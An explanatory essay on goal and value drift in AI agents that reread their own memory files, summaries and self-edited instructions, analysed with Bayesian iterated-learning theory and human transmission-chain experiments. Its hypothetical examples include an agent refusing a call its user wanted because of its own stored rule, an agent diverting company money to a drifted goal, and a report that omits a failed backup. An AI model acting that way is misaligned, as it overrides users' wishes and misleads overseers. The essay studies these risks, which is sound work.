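# How AI agents' goals and values drift when they repeatedly read their own outputs

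## What an AI agent carries forward from its own past

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Some agents now run for weeks, working largely from text they wrote themselves, such as old messages, summaries, notes, and sometimes their own instructions. Any slant in that text becomes part of the model's input at the next step, so the agent's goals and priorities may shift even though nobody set out to change them.

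In OpenClaw, for example, a program for running a personal assistant with access to someone's messages, files and calendar, the agent carries its past forward in files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the agent keeps a dated file of detailed notes for each day and a compact file, MEMORY.md, for lasting facts and decisions. A new session starts with MEMORY.md and the notes from today and yesterday loaded. A background process, which the developers call dreaming, moves useful parts of the daily notes into MEMORY.md. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, as the developers tell the agent in *AGENTS.md*, the standing instructions that come with the program: "You wake up fresh each session. These files are your continuity."

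Suppose the user of such an agent cancels two breakfast meetings in one week. On Thursday evening the agent notes that the user dislikes early meetings. On Friday morning it reads the note, declines an 8 a.m. call, and adds that it is protecting the user's mornings. A week later the dreaming process condenses both notes into one line of MEMORY.md, "keep mornings free." In the third week the agent turns down a call that the user badly wanted. No single step was unreasonable, but the agent relied only on a rule it had written from its own notes, and neither the notes nor MEMORY.md still mentions the two cancellations.

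People already run agents that carry their own output from one session to the next. Wick, the public notebook of an agent built on one of Anthropic's Claude models, had recorded 111 wakings by late October 2026. In one entry, the agent writes that "the days are held in the notes, not in me." OpenAI was testing a mode in which its coding agent Codex keeps working until someone puts it to sleep, and sets itself follow-up tasks from one session to the next, according to a Wired report relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026).

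### The parts of an agent

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The only other information it has is its context, which is the text it is given on each run.

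The context window is the maximum size of that text. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the limit for current flagship Claude models as a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. A chat feels continuous only because every turn re-sends the whole text. The text usually begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions that sets the model's role and rules and is typically written by a developer rather than the user.

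Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is anything the model can operate by writing a command, such as a search engine or a file editor. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes memory management in its definition, which seems right for agents that run for weeks.

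A little notation makes the loop exact. Let *w* stand for the weights, *c*ₜ for the context at step *t*, and *x*ₜ for what the model writes at that step. The output is a draw from a probability distribution:

*x*ₜ ~ *p*(*x* | *c*ₜ, *w*)

The software around the model then builds the next context out of the old one, the new output, and whatever came in from outside, *o*ₜ, such as a user's message or a search result:

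*c*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*c*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The designers choose the rule *U*, which might append everything, summarise, or copy a few lines to a file. Because the model has no other storage, *x*ₜ can affect later outputs only by entering a later context or by changing *w*. An agent also comes across traces it left in the world, such as code it wrote last week, but for present purposes these work much like stored notes. A feedback loop exists whenever a model's output becomes part of what it reads or trains on next.

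### Four routes back

| Route | What the agent writes | What drops out | What comes back | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running context | Replies and tool commands | Little, until the window fills; then most of the detail | The full record, or a summary plus the latest turns | No |
| Stored memory | Selected notes, kept in files | Whatever it did not note | Files loaded at the start of a session or found by search | No |
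| Self-edited instructions | Rules for itself, descriptions of its own character | The wording it replaced | The whole file, every session | No |
| Training data | Text that developers select for training | Whatever the selection misses, rare things above all | No text; only the effect on the weights | Yes |

The running context is the most faithful of these while the session fits in the window. When it no longer fits, the software uses compaction, in which a model, usually the same one, replaces the older turns with a summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, discards redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary can omit details that turn out to matter later.

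How much an agent loses when its history is summarised depends on engineering that users rarely see. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes a built-in summariser that takes in at most about 40,000 tokens of conversation. With a million-token window, compaction begins at 750,000 tokens, so the summary of a full session is based on roughly a twentieth of it. Half of the 40,000-token limit goes to the newest messages and a quarter to the user's older ones, because those contain the requests and corrections. A shortened copy of the user's current request survives even repeated compactions. The summariser is also instructed to keep the facts in the previous summary, so by the third or fourth compaction the model has the early part of the session only as a summary of summaries. The full transcript stays on disk, but the agent sees it only if something prompts it to look.

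Less gets into stored memory, because the agent chooses what to write down. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that it has to choose before it knows what will come next. Anthropic uses the term "agent memory" only for knowledge that lasts between sessions, which excludes compaction and changes to the weights, according to the Chinese news report 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates why such memory is useful with the example of a debugging assistant that lacks it and, on Monday, retries the exact fix that crashed the build on Friday.

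Many systems also have a model review and rewrite the notes. Anthropic offers developers a scheduled process called dreaming, which reviews past sessions, extracts patterns and curates the stored memories (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). OpenClaw's version promotes a note to long-term memory only if it passes several tests, including one based on how often the agent has recalled it. That test is sensible, but it makes notes the agent already relies on more likely to become permanent. This creates a small feedback loop within the larger one, in which the agent repeatedly reads its own outputs.

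Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, studied coding agents that could carry almost nothing forward except what they had written down. They left the agents alone on a simulated island for thirty hours, with a body to move around in and no assigned task. Every hour the software wiped the session and reset the island to its starting state. The agent's own files carried over: a log of events, a file of knowledge and techniques, and any notes or programs it had made.

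Instructions have a broader effect than notes once they are back in the context. A note about the user's mornings is one fact among many, but a line about what sort of agent this is affects how the model handles all the other facts. OpenClaw keeps such lines in a file named SOUL.md. The *SOUL.md template* ends by inviting the agent to revise the file ("This file is yours to evolve"), on the sole condition that it tells the user about any change. The standing instructions in AGENTS.md also include updating that file when the agent learns a lesson. OpenClaw supplies a prompt that users can paste in to have the agent rewrite its SOUL.md with stronger opinions and without any rule that sounds corporate, though the same page recommends keeping versions of the file if the user wants a stable personality.

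Designers can close this route. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, also has a SOUL.md, but there the user writes it. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* says that the file comes first in the system prompt and that the software never overwrites an existing one. Such a file is an anchor, meaning fixed information that the model rereads at every step. The two products use the same file name for opposite arrangements, so the name alone doesn't show whether an agent can edit its own character.

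An agent's past outputs can also reach it through training data, though this route is slower than the others. Developers select some of the text a model writes and later train the same model or a successor on it. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, calls the likely consequences a pressing question. Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the loss of diversity and quality that can follow after several generations of this training. With the other routes, a worried user can open the file, read it and delete a line, but text can't be removed this way once the model has been trained on it.

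### Reading a copy of itself

Sometimes the text an agent reads comes from another running instance of the same model. In a common design, a lead agent assigns work to sub-agents, each with a clean context. Anthropic reports that a sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent then plans its next step from that summary. In other designs, two copies of the model talk to each other.

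An agent that reads text written by a copy of itself is in much the same position as one that reads its own notes from yesterday. In the notation above, the next output depends on *c* and *w*, and the copy that wrote the text in *c* has the same *w*, with the same leanings. Yesterday's notes also come from a separate run of the model, since nothing of that session is still running. The labelling does differ. A copy's words may reach the model marked as a user's message or a tool's result, and the model may well give those a different weight from words marked as its own. The writer can also be a different model. OpenClaw, for example, lets users assign another model to write the compaction summaries, and that model's leanings then enter the text the agent reads as its own past.

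### What can drift

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour moves away from the goal it was assigned. For example, a company might tell an agent to cut its cloud-computing bill. The agent keeps finding slow pages, writes notes on how to fix them, and rereads those notes as it works. After a month, it spends most of its effort, and more of the company's money, on making pages faster. If the company had asked for faster pages instead, the agent would be following instructions, so drift can only be measured against the goal someone actually assigned.

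Value drift is a change in the general priorities that an agent states or acts on, whatever its task. For example, an agent might become more inclined to smooth things over than to report bad news, whether in emails, code reviews or budget reports. None of its assignments mentioned candour, and it may still be doing every job it was given.

An agent's stated values are what it says it cares about, and its enacted values are the priorities its choices show. The two can differ, and one can change without the other. When asked, the cloud-bill agent may write that honesty comes first, even though its Friday report leaves out the failed backup. An agent could rewrite its entire SOUL.md and behave as before, or keep the file word for word while its behavior changes. A questionnaire measures only stated values. Neither definition requires a model to have values in any deeper sense, because both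 refer only to text and choices that someone can record.

An agent can also get worse at its job while its goals stay the same. Models recall details less accurately as their context grows longer, which Anthropic calls context rot. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two further ways this can happen when an agent rewrites its own memory. Repeated summarising gradually distorts facts ("semantic drift"), and the agent reinforces a poor way of working until it becomes routine ("procedural drift"). The paper adds that such errors persist and accumulate, whereas a faulty lookup in a fixed database affects only one answer.

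Lost competence and a changed goal can look identical from outside. The assistant that refused the morning call was more likely acting on a false belief about what its user wanted than pursuing a goal of its own. One rough test is to supply the missing fact. An agent with a false belief should return to the task once it learns that the user is happy to take calls at eight, while an agent whose goal has changed would have no particular reason to. The test is imperfect because a firm correction can also make a drifted agent return to the task, at least for a while.

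### Bartlett's chains and the open question

Psychologists studied loops like these long before language models existed. In experiments published in 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had a participant study a story or a picture and then reproduce it from memory. Each later participant saw only the previous participant's reproduction. Bartlett wanted to know how the material changed through what people left out and what they added. A sequence in which each learner receives only what the previous one produced is called a transmission chain. Smith uses the term iterated learning for the wider process of learning from someone who learned in the same way. Linguists took up iterated learning in the late 1990s to explain how languages change. An agent's notes closely resemble a transmission chain. Each session corresponds to a participant, the memory file to the reproduction, and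 the size of the file to the limits of human recall. The limit on how much passes from one step to the next is called the bottleneck.

If a hundred copies of the same assistant each started with a different first page of notes and ran for a year with nobody correcting them, they might all end up with much the same priorities. In that case the loop of rereading their own notes has an attractor, a state that it approaches from many different starting points, and the first page mattered far less than the model's training. Alternatively, each copy might stay close to the priorities set by its first page or by some accident in its first week. This is lock-in, and it would give a lot of influence to whoever writes the first page. The copies might also keep drifting, in which case inspecting one on the first day would reveal little about its priorities on the three-hundredth. A mathematical result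 for one idealised kind of learner supports the attractor case. When each learner learns from the previous one's output, the chain comes to reflect what the learners expected before they saw any data.

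## Why chains of learners converge on what they already expected

That result comes from Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. They studied what happens to a language when each generation learns it from the speech of the one before. They represented learners' expectations as a prior, the probabilities learners give to the possible languages before hearing anyone speak, and proved that the first speaker's language has no influence in the long run. The proof uses no facts about language, so it covers anything a learner can pick up by watching others, including a habit or a priority.

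A chain of office assistants can serve as an example. A cautious assistant usually asks before sending an email in the boss's name, while a bold one usually sends it straight away. For each email, an assistant follows their leaning with probability 0.8. Each new assistant watches the previous one handle two emails, guesses that person's leaning, and adopts it, then handles two emails while the next newcomer watches. Before watching anyone, every newcomer assigns a probability of 0.7 to a colleague being cautious and 0.3 to their being bold.

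### What one learner concludes

Let *h* stand for a hypothesis about the previous learner (here, "cautious" or "bold") and *x* for what that learner was seen to do. The prior is *p*(*h*). The likelihood, *p*(*x* | *h*), is the probability of those acts if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the learner's probability for each hypothesis after seeing the acts:

*p*(*h* | *x*) = *p*(*x* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) = Σₕ *p*(*x* | *h*) *p*(*h*)

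The denominator is the probability of the acts averaged over the hypotheses, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. For the assistants there are only three cases.

| What the newcomer sees | Probability if the predecessor is cautious | Probability if the predecessor is bold | Newcomer's posterior for cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks both times | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.974 |
| Asks once, sends once | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.700 |
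| Sends both times | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.127 |

In the bottom row, the cautious hypothesis scores 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.028 and the bold one scores 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.192, so the probability of cautious is 0.028 / 0.220, or about 0.13. The middle row matters most for what follows. Cautious and bold assistants are equally likely to produce one act of each kind, so the newcomer learns nothing from seeing this and keeps its prior.

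Griffiths and Kalish prefer to think of a learner's prior as the amount of evidence the learner would need before adopting a hypothesis, rather than as a considered opinion. The prior includes anything that makes one conclusion easier to reach than another, such as a poor memory or experience in an unrelated area. The result applies, at least roughly, to any learner whose conclusions come close to those of Bayes' rule, even if the learner doesn't calculate anything.

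### From one learner to the next

A posterior gives each hypothesis a probability, but a learner still has to settle on one. Griffiths and Kalish first suppose that learners sample, choosing each hypothesis with a probability equal to its posterior. So of a thousand newcomers who saw two emails sent without asking, about 127 would become cautious anyway. Psychologists often find that people choose this way too, and call it probability matching.

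The probability of passing from hypothesis *h* in one learner to *h*′ in the next is then a sum over everything the next learner might see:

*Q*(*h*′ | *h*) = Σₓ *p*(*h*′ | *x*) *p*(*x* | *h*)

A bold assistant has a cautious successor with probability 0.04 × 0.974 + 0.32 × 0.700 + 0.64 × 0.127, or 0.344. The same calculation for a cautious assistant gives 0.852, so its successor is bold with probability 0.148. These probabilities form the transition matrix, which has one column for each current hypothesis and one row for each next hypothesis. The matrix defines a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one.

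If the chain starts with a bold assistant, the next one is cautious with probability 0.344. The one after that can be cautious following either a cautious assistant or a bold one, so its probability of being cautious is 0.344 × 0.852 + 0.656 × 0.344, or 0.52. Over the next three steps, the probability rises to 0.61, 0.65 and 0.68. If the chain starts with a cautious assistant, the probability is 0.85 for the next one, then falls to 0.78, 0.74 and 0.72. Both sequences approach 0.7, the prior.

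### Why the prior is the resting point

To prove that this is no accident of the numbers, suppose that at some point in the chain the probabilities of the hypotheses already equal the prior. The probability that the next learner holds *h*′ is then:

Σₕ *Q*(*h*′ | *h*) *p*(*h*) = Σₕ Σₓ *p*(*h*′ | *x*) *p*(*x* | *h*) *p*(*h*)

= Σₓ *p*(*h*′ | *x*) *p*(*x*)

= Σₓ *p*(*x* | *h*′) *p*(*h*′)

= *p*(*h*′)

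The first line writes out *Q*. The second sums over *h* first, which turns *p*(*x* | *h*) *p*(*h*) into *p*(*x*), the denominator of Bayes' rule. The third follows from Bayes' rule, because *p*(*h*′ | *x*) *p*(*x*) equals *p*(*x* | *h*′) *p*(*h*′). The last follows because the probabilities of everything a holder of *h*′ might do add up to one. So a chain that has reached the prior stays there, which makes the prior a stationary distribution. By a standard theorem about Markov chains, if every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't run in a fixed cycle, there is only one stationary distribution and the chain approaches it from any start.

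In the example, 70 of every 100 chains would have a cautious assistant at that stage. About 10 of those 70 switch to bold at the next step (0.148 × 70), and about 10 of the 30 bold ones switch to cautious (0.344 × 30), so the totals stay about the same.

Griffiths and Kalish also offer a more intuitive explanation. The information the first learner saw enters the chain only once and reaches each later learner less directly, while the prior enters again with every learner. They also noticed that iterated learning is the same procedure as Gibbs sampling, a method statisticians use to draw examples from a complicated distribution by fixing one part, drawing the other at random, and then swapping. Here the two parts are the hypothesis and the behaviour. In both procedures, the influence of the starting point fades with repetition. By the same argument, the probabilities of different behaviours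 approach those of a learner who picked a hypothesis from the prior and acted on it.

The proportion of time a chain of assistants spends on each hypothesis converges, but no individual chain ever settles down. The University of Edinburgh's *Simulating Language 2015, lecture 13 pre-reading* (2015) describes the same pattern in languages, where the language may still change from time to time while the proportion of time that each type takes up stays the same. Run for long enough, the assistants alternate between cautious spells averaging about seven people and bold spells averaging about three. If a hundred such chains started from a hundred different first pages, about seventy would be cautious on any late date, though not always the same seventy. The loop has an attractor in the ordinary sense only if the prior puts nearly all its weight on one hypothesis or on a few similar ones. If the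 prior is spread evenly, the chain's starting point stops mattering and the chain keeps moving between hypotheses.

### How fast a chain forgets its start

A chain may need four learners to forget its start, or four thousand. The speed depends on a number called the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix, λ₂. (The first eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the stationary distribution.) With two hypotheses it has a simple formula:

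λ₂ = 1 − *Q*(cautious | bold) − *Q*(bold | cautious)

For the assistants this is 1 − 0.344 − 0.148, or 0.508. Each step multiplies the distance between the current probability and the prior by 0.508, so the distance roughly halves. From a bold start, it falls from 0.70 to 0.36, 0.18, 0.09 and then 0.05.

Better evidence makes the chain converge more slowly. If each newcomer watches ten emails instead of two, a bold assistant has a cautious successor only 4% of the time, because newcomers rarely misjudge a leaning from ten acts. λ₂ rises to 0.946, the distance to the prior takes about twelve learners to halve, and the chain needs nearly fifty learners to get as close to the prior as it previously did in four. More consistent behaviour also slows convergence. If newcomers watch only two emails but the acts match the leaning 99% of the time, the distance takes about 34 learners to halve. Over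 a short stretch of such a chain, the starting point would appear to determine the leaning permanently.

The bottleneck, here the number of emails a newcomer watches, affects how fast a sampling chain converges but not its end point, which stays at 0.7. Griffiths and Kalish checked this in a simulation with 260 miniature languages, four of them compositional (the parts of an utterance correspond to the parts of its meaning) and 256 arbitrary. Each language appeared about as often as its prior probability implied, whether learners heard one utterance or ten. With ten, the chains stayed on the same language for longer.

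### The conditions

The theorem requires all learners to have the same prior and to act on a given hypothesis in the same way. They must also interpret behaviour correctly, so the 0.8 they assume when they watch a colleague must match how colleagues really act. Each may learn only from the one before, with no outside data. If the boss told every third newcomer that asking first is a waste of time, the chain might not end at 0.7.

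The remaining condition rules out absorbing states, which a chain can enter but never leave. Suppose assistants always acted according to their leaning. A single email would then reveal that leaning with certainty, every successor would copy it, and the chain would be locked in to the first assistant's leaning forever. In the formula, both switching probabilities would be zero and λ₂ would be 1, so the distance would never shrink. In this two-hypothesis case, any noise in the behaviour, or any act that both kinds of assistant might perform, is enough to prevent permanent lock-in, though the chain may still move very slowly.

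Griffiths and Kalish showed that the result doesn't require a single chain of learners. It also holds in a very large population where everyone learns from a randomly chosen member, as long as no language gives its speakers an advantage in passing it on. The share of the population holding each hypothesis then approaches that hypothesis's prior probability. An agent that keeps rereading its own notes meets some of these conditions and breaks others.

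### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

So far, each new assistant has sampled its leaning from the posterior. Suppose instead that each newcomer adopts whichever leaning has the higher posterior probability. Statisticians call this the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, choice, and it's sensible because it gives the newcomer the best chance of matching its predecessor. The posteriors in the table don't change, but a newcomer that has seen one act of each kind now becomes cautious every time, whereas a sampler would do so 70% of the time.

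A cautious assistant then has a bold successor only if it sends both emails without asking, which happens with probability 0.04. A bold assistant has a cautious successor if it asks at least once, which happens with probability 0.36. In a two-state chain, the long-run share of one state is the probability of switching into it divided by the sum of the two switching probabilities. The long-run share of cautious assistants is therefore 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 0.9.

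The prior of 0.7 for cautious does not appear in that calculation. It only determined that newcomers who see mixed evidence become cautious, and a prior of 0.51 would have had the same effect. The chain ends at the same place for any prior between 0.5 and 16/17 (about 0.94), because mixed evidence still makes a newcomer cautious and two bold acts still make one bold.

| Prior for cautious | Where samplers settle | Where maximisers settle |
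|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In the top row, learners who are almost indifferent produce a chain that is cautious nine times out of ten. The chain amplifies their prior instead of converging to it, and this limits what an observer can infer from its long-run behaviour. If the learners sample, that behaviour shows how strongly they leaned, but if they maximise, it shows which way they leaned and very little about how strongly.

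Amplification depends on ambiguous evidence. If each newcomer watches three emails instead of two, a tie is impossible. A prior of 0.7 is then too weak to outweigh a two-to-one majority, so it never affects a decision, and the chain settles at 0.5. Griffiths and Kalish found the same dependence in their two-language example. For maximisers, the long-run share of each language was the same over a wide range of priors. It depended on how often speakers of the two languages would say the same thing and how often they made mistakes.

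The distinction between samplers and maximisers resolved a puzzle about the evolution of language. Computer simulations had repeatedly produced regular languages from learners with no strong preference for regularity, and the outcome had seemed to depend on the size of the bottleneck. *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, called those results "mysterious" in light of a theorem in which the bottleneck has no effect on the outcome. The paper explained that the theorem had been proved for samplers, and it tried maximisers instead. Its miniature languages had four meanings, each of which a speaker could express with any of four patterns, much as English verbs form the past tense in different ways. A language was fully regular if all four meanings used the same pattern. Learners had a mild preference for regularity, which made any one fully regular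 language 1.7 times as probable as any one fully irregular language before they saw any data.

Only four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, and together they held about 2% of the prior. After iterated learning by maximisers, they made up about 58% of the long-run distribution when each learner heard ten examples, and about 84% when each heard three. So for maximisers the bottleneck does change the long-run distribution, and in this model a tighter bottleneck (fewer examples) further exaggerated the prior's preference for regular languages. Dowman and colleagues concluded that the order in which a prior ranks the languages often matters more than the size of the differences in their prior probabilities.

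Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths extended this work in a 2007 journal paper that compares a strong preference for regularity with a very weak one. Under the strong preference, a fully regular language starts out 24 times as probable as a fully irregular one, and under the weak preference only about 1.16 times. Samplers would reproduce that difference, but maximisers' languages end up overwhelmingly regular in both cases. In *Simulating Language 8*, Kirby sums up the result as "Strength of language universal independent of strength of innate preference." He adds that it holds only if learners pick the best hypothesis.

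A chain can exaggerate what its learners expected even if they don't strictly maximise. Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths also considered learners on a scale between sampling and maximising, who raise their posterior probabilities to some power before sampling, which makes the likelier options likelier still. Squaring the assistants' posteriors, for example, moves the end point from 0.7 to 0.78.

### Chains of human learners

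Kalish, Griffiths and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky tested the theory on 288 psychology students, using a task for which earlier research had established what people expect. Each student saw a horizontal bar and adjusted a vertical bar to the height that went with it. In fifty training trials, the computer showed the correct height after each attempt. The student then did fifty test trials without corrections. Without the student's knowledge, the answers from these trials became the "correct" heights for the next student.

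The experiment used 32 chains of nine students. Eight chains began with heights that rose steadily with width, eight with heights that fell, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs. People learn the rising relation most easily, and 28 chains had arrived at it by the end. Three chains ended with the falling line, and one hadn't settled. The researchers read the exceptions as a sign that people's prior gives the falling line some weight too. That's plausible, but two of those three chains had started with the falling line, and nine generations may not have been enough to erase the effect of that start.

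In *The evolution of frequency distributions*, Reali and Griffiths (2009) chose a task where a single learner's bias is hard to see. Thirty students saw six unfamiliar objects ten times each, every time with one of two made-up names. An object might appear three times with the first name and seven times with the second. The students then chose a name for each object ten times. They came close to copying the proportions they had seen. Names that had appeared 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times out of ten were chosen, on average, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 3.6, 4.7 and 5 times. Only six of the thirty students used a single name for each object throughout. These results alone would suggest that people have little objection to an object having two names.

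The results were very different when fifty more students formed ten chains of five, with each student learning from the previous one's choices. By the fourth generation, every object in every chain had exactly one name. A similar study by Smith and Wonnacott, described in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, found that unpredictable variation gradually disappeared from an artificial language passed along a chain, even though individual learners were only weakly biased against such variation.

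Reali and Griffiths ran ten more chains to test whether chains of this kind drift to an extreme whatever people expect. These chains used coin flips, where most people expect something near an even split. The experimenter secretly switched to a two-headed or two-tailed coin so that the first person in each chain saw nine heads and one tail, or the reverse. Each person then predicted ten further flips, and those predictions set the proportions of heads and tails shown to the next person. Nine of the ten chains moved back towards the middle. In the tenth, the first participant saw nine tails and predicted ten, so the next saw only tails, and the chain stayed at the extreme. A prior with two peaks fitted the data better than a prior with one. It gave most of its weight to a fair coin and about 5% to a heavily biased one, so a chain that reaches the smaller peak can stay there for some time.

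The results of the naming experiment suggest that people had a strong bias that was hard to see in any one learner, although researchers often cite the experiment as a case of weak biases with strong effects. Reali and Griffiths found that a model of sampling learners predicted the choices better than one of maximisers, giving the right answer with probability 0.41 against 0.30. Samplers don't amplify their biases, so on this model the prior must already have been strong. The best-fitting version put nearly all its weight on objects having a single name. Such a prior hardly shows in one person, because ten observations outweigh it. Someone who has heard a name three times in ten would, on average, estimate its frequency at 0.301. A test of a single step can therefore miss a strong expectation that determines where the chain ends up.

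These experiments are good evidence that chains of real people move towards what people find natural, sometimes within a handful of steps. But the participants matched bars, named objects and made predictions about coins. Nobody measured their values or asked them to choose between competing priorities. Griffiths and Kalish suggested that legends, religious concepts and social norms should come to fit people's biases in the same way. For norms, this is a prediction from the theorem that these experiments did not test.

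## What the theory predicts for one agent that reads its own record

An agent that reads its own notes is a chain in which one learner plays every part. In one of Bartlett's chains, a drawing of an owl turned into a cat as participants redrew it from memory. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, point out that this experiment "fails miserably if you try it yourself", because anyone who plays all the parts remembers the earlier drawings. Ferdinand and Perfors (2020), in *The evolution of category systems within and between learners*, note that learning within one mind and learning passed between people have deep mathematical parallels and some obvious differences.

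A language model with an empty context has no record of its last session, so it is effectively a new participant. With its full record loaded, it resembles the person trying the experiment alone. The prediction therefore depends on what the software puts back into the context.

The office assistant example can be adapted to a single agent. Each new session takes the place of a newcomer and reads how the previous session handled two emails. The numbers stay the same, including the prior of 0.7 for cautious. The calculations apply standard results to a case not discussed in the original work, so they are predictions, not measurements of any real agent.

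### Only the latest output survives

If the software deletes everything except the last session's two emails, Griffiths and Kalish's theorem applies directly. The theorem assumes that all learners share the same prior, which seems more likely to hold for the agent than for people because every session runs on the same weights. In the long run, the agent is cautious in 70% of its sessions, whatever its first page of notes contained.

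The agent's leaning on a given day is much less predictable, and it often differs between two days. If someone finds the agent bold on Monday, the probability that it is cautious ten sessions later is 0.699, almost exactly what they would have guessed without checking. Over a year, though, such agents behave alike. The usual formula for the spread of an average along a two-state chain is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + λ₂)/(1 − λ₂)), which comes to about 0.04 for 365 sessions, so nearly all the agents would be cautious in between 62% and 78% of their sessions. Each agent's share of cautious sessions would also change very little from one year to the next.

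### An instruction that comes back every time

Most agents also reread something that nobody edits, such as a system prompt. Call this anchor *a*, and suppose it favours bold by 4 to 1, meaning that the agent considers such an instruction four times as probable if bold is the right leaning. Before the agent looks at any old emails, Bayes' rule gives:

*p*(cautious | *a*) = (0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4) = 0.7 / 1.9 ≈ 0.37

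Each session then combines this updated prior with the two emails it reads. As long as the emails depend only on the leaning of the session that handled them, the earlier proof goes through with *p*(*h* | *a*) wherever it had *p*(*h*):

Σₕ *Q*(*h*′ | *h*, *a*) *p*(*h* | *a*) = Σₓ *p*(*h*′ | *x*, *a*) *p*(*x* | *a*) = *p*(*h*′ | *a*)

The resting point moves from 0.7 to 0.37. It doesn't fall further even if the agent reads the instruction a thousand times, because each session starts from the same weights and the instruction counts only once per session. A fixed prompt therefore has a lasting but limited effect, and the model's training still partly determines where the chain ends up.

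If an agent always adopts the likelier leaning, an instruction has either no effect or a large one. Without an instruction, this agent is cautious 90% of the time. An instruction favouring bold by 2 to 1 changes nothing, because mixed evidence still tips the agent towards caution. At 3 to 1, mixed evidence tips it towards bold, and it is cautious only 10% of the time. The switch comes at 7 to 3, where the instruction exactly cancels the prior. A developer who tested two mild wordings on such an agent could conclude that prompts don't matter, even though a slightly stronger wording could make it bold most of the time.

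The calculation also assumes that the agent reads its old work correctly. *When extremists win*, by Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, describes a jury whose members vote in turn on a notepad, where each can see the imprint of the previous vote. All the jurors saw the same trial and give the plaintiff's case a probability of 0.6. But each also treats the previous vote as separate evidence that is right 90% of the time. After many votes, the plaintiff's share of the votes is 67%, because the jurors count the trial twice.

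An agent can make the same mistake with its instructions. It reads "act without checking in", writes in its notes that this user likes quick action, and at the next session treats the note as confirmation, which gives the instruction more influence than its author intended. If the anchored agent records its leaning exactly but treats that record as 90% reliable evidence, the same arithmetic used for the jurors shows that it settles at 0.28 instead of 0.37.

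### The whole record comes back

If the software instead deletes nothing, the agent rereads every email it has ever handled before each new one. With only two possible leanings, it soon becomes nearly certain of one. Once it has asked five more times than it has sent without asking, the odds in favour of the cautious leaning are more than 2,000 to 1, and a reversal is very unlikely. Of a hundred such agents, about seventy end up permanently cautious and the other thirty permanently bold.

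A hundred agents that keep only their latest output would also include about seventy cautious ones on any late date, so a researcher can't tell the two groups apart with one survey. The researcher has to survey the same agents again later to see whether the same seventy are still cautious.

Habits usually come in degrees, so a better model lets the agent's rate of asking lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A common choice of prior for an unknown proportion is the beta distribution, whose two parameters act like imaginary earlier observations. Beta(7,3) amounts to having already seen seven emails where the agent asked and three where it didn't. If it has since handled *n* emails and asked about *k* of them, its probability of asking about the next one is:

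*p*ₙ = (7 + *k*) / (10 + *n*)

This is the rule of a Pólya urn, which *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) explains in connection with controlled studies of prompting. Suppose an urn holds seven white balls and three black ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw makes the colour drawn a little more likely next time.

The average over many agents never moves. If the agent asks, its next probability is (8 + *k*)/(11 + *n*), and if it doesn't, (7 + *k*)/(11 + *n*). Weighting these by *p*ₙ and 1 − *p*ₙ gives:

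(7 + *k* + *p*ₙ) / (11 + *n*) = *p*ₙ(10 + *n* + 1) / (11 + *n*) = *p*ₙ

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 settles at some value, and *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) builds on this theorem. Each agent's rate of asking therefore settles at a fixed value, but that value differs from agent to agent. The final rates follow the prior, Beta(7,3), with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.14. About 9% of the agents (exactly 46/512) settle below one half. These agents usually send without asking, although they have the same weights and began with the same expectation as the others. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) calls the urn non-ergodic, because the frequencies in a single run don't approach one predetermined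 distribution.

Early entries have much more influence than late ones. If someone seeds the new agent's record with ten emails sent without asking, the expected final rate of asking drops from 0.7 to 0.35. If the same ten emails are added after a thousand in which the agent asked at a rate of 0.7, the expected final rate drops only to 0.693. When the record is kept complete, early entries have a large and permanent effect, whether someone planted them or they arose by chance.

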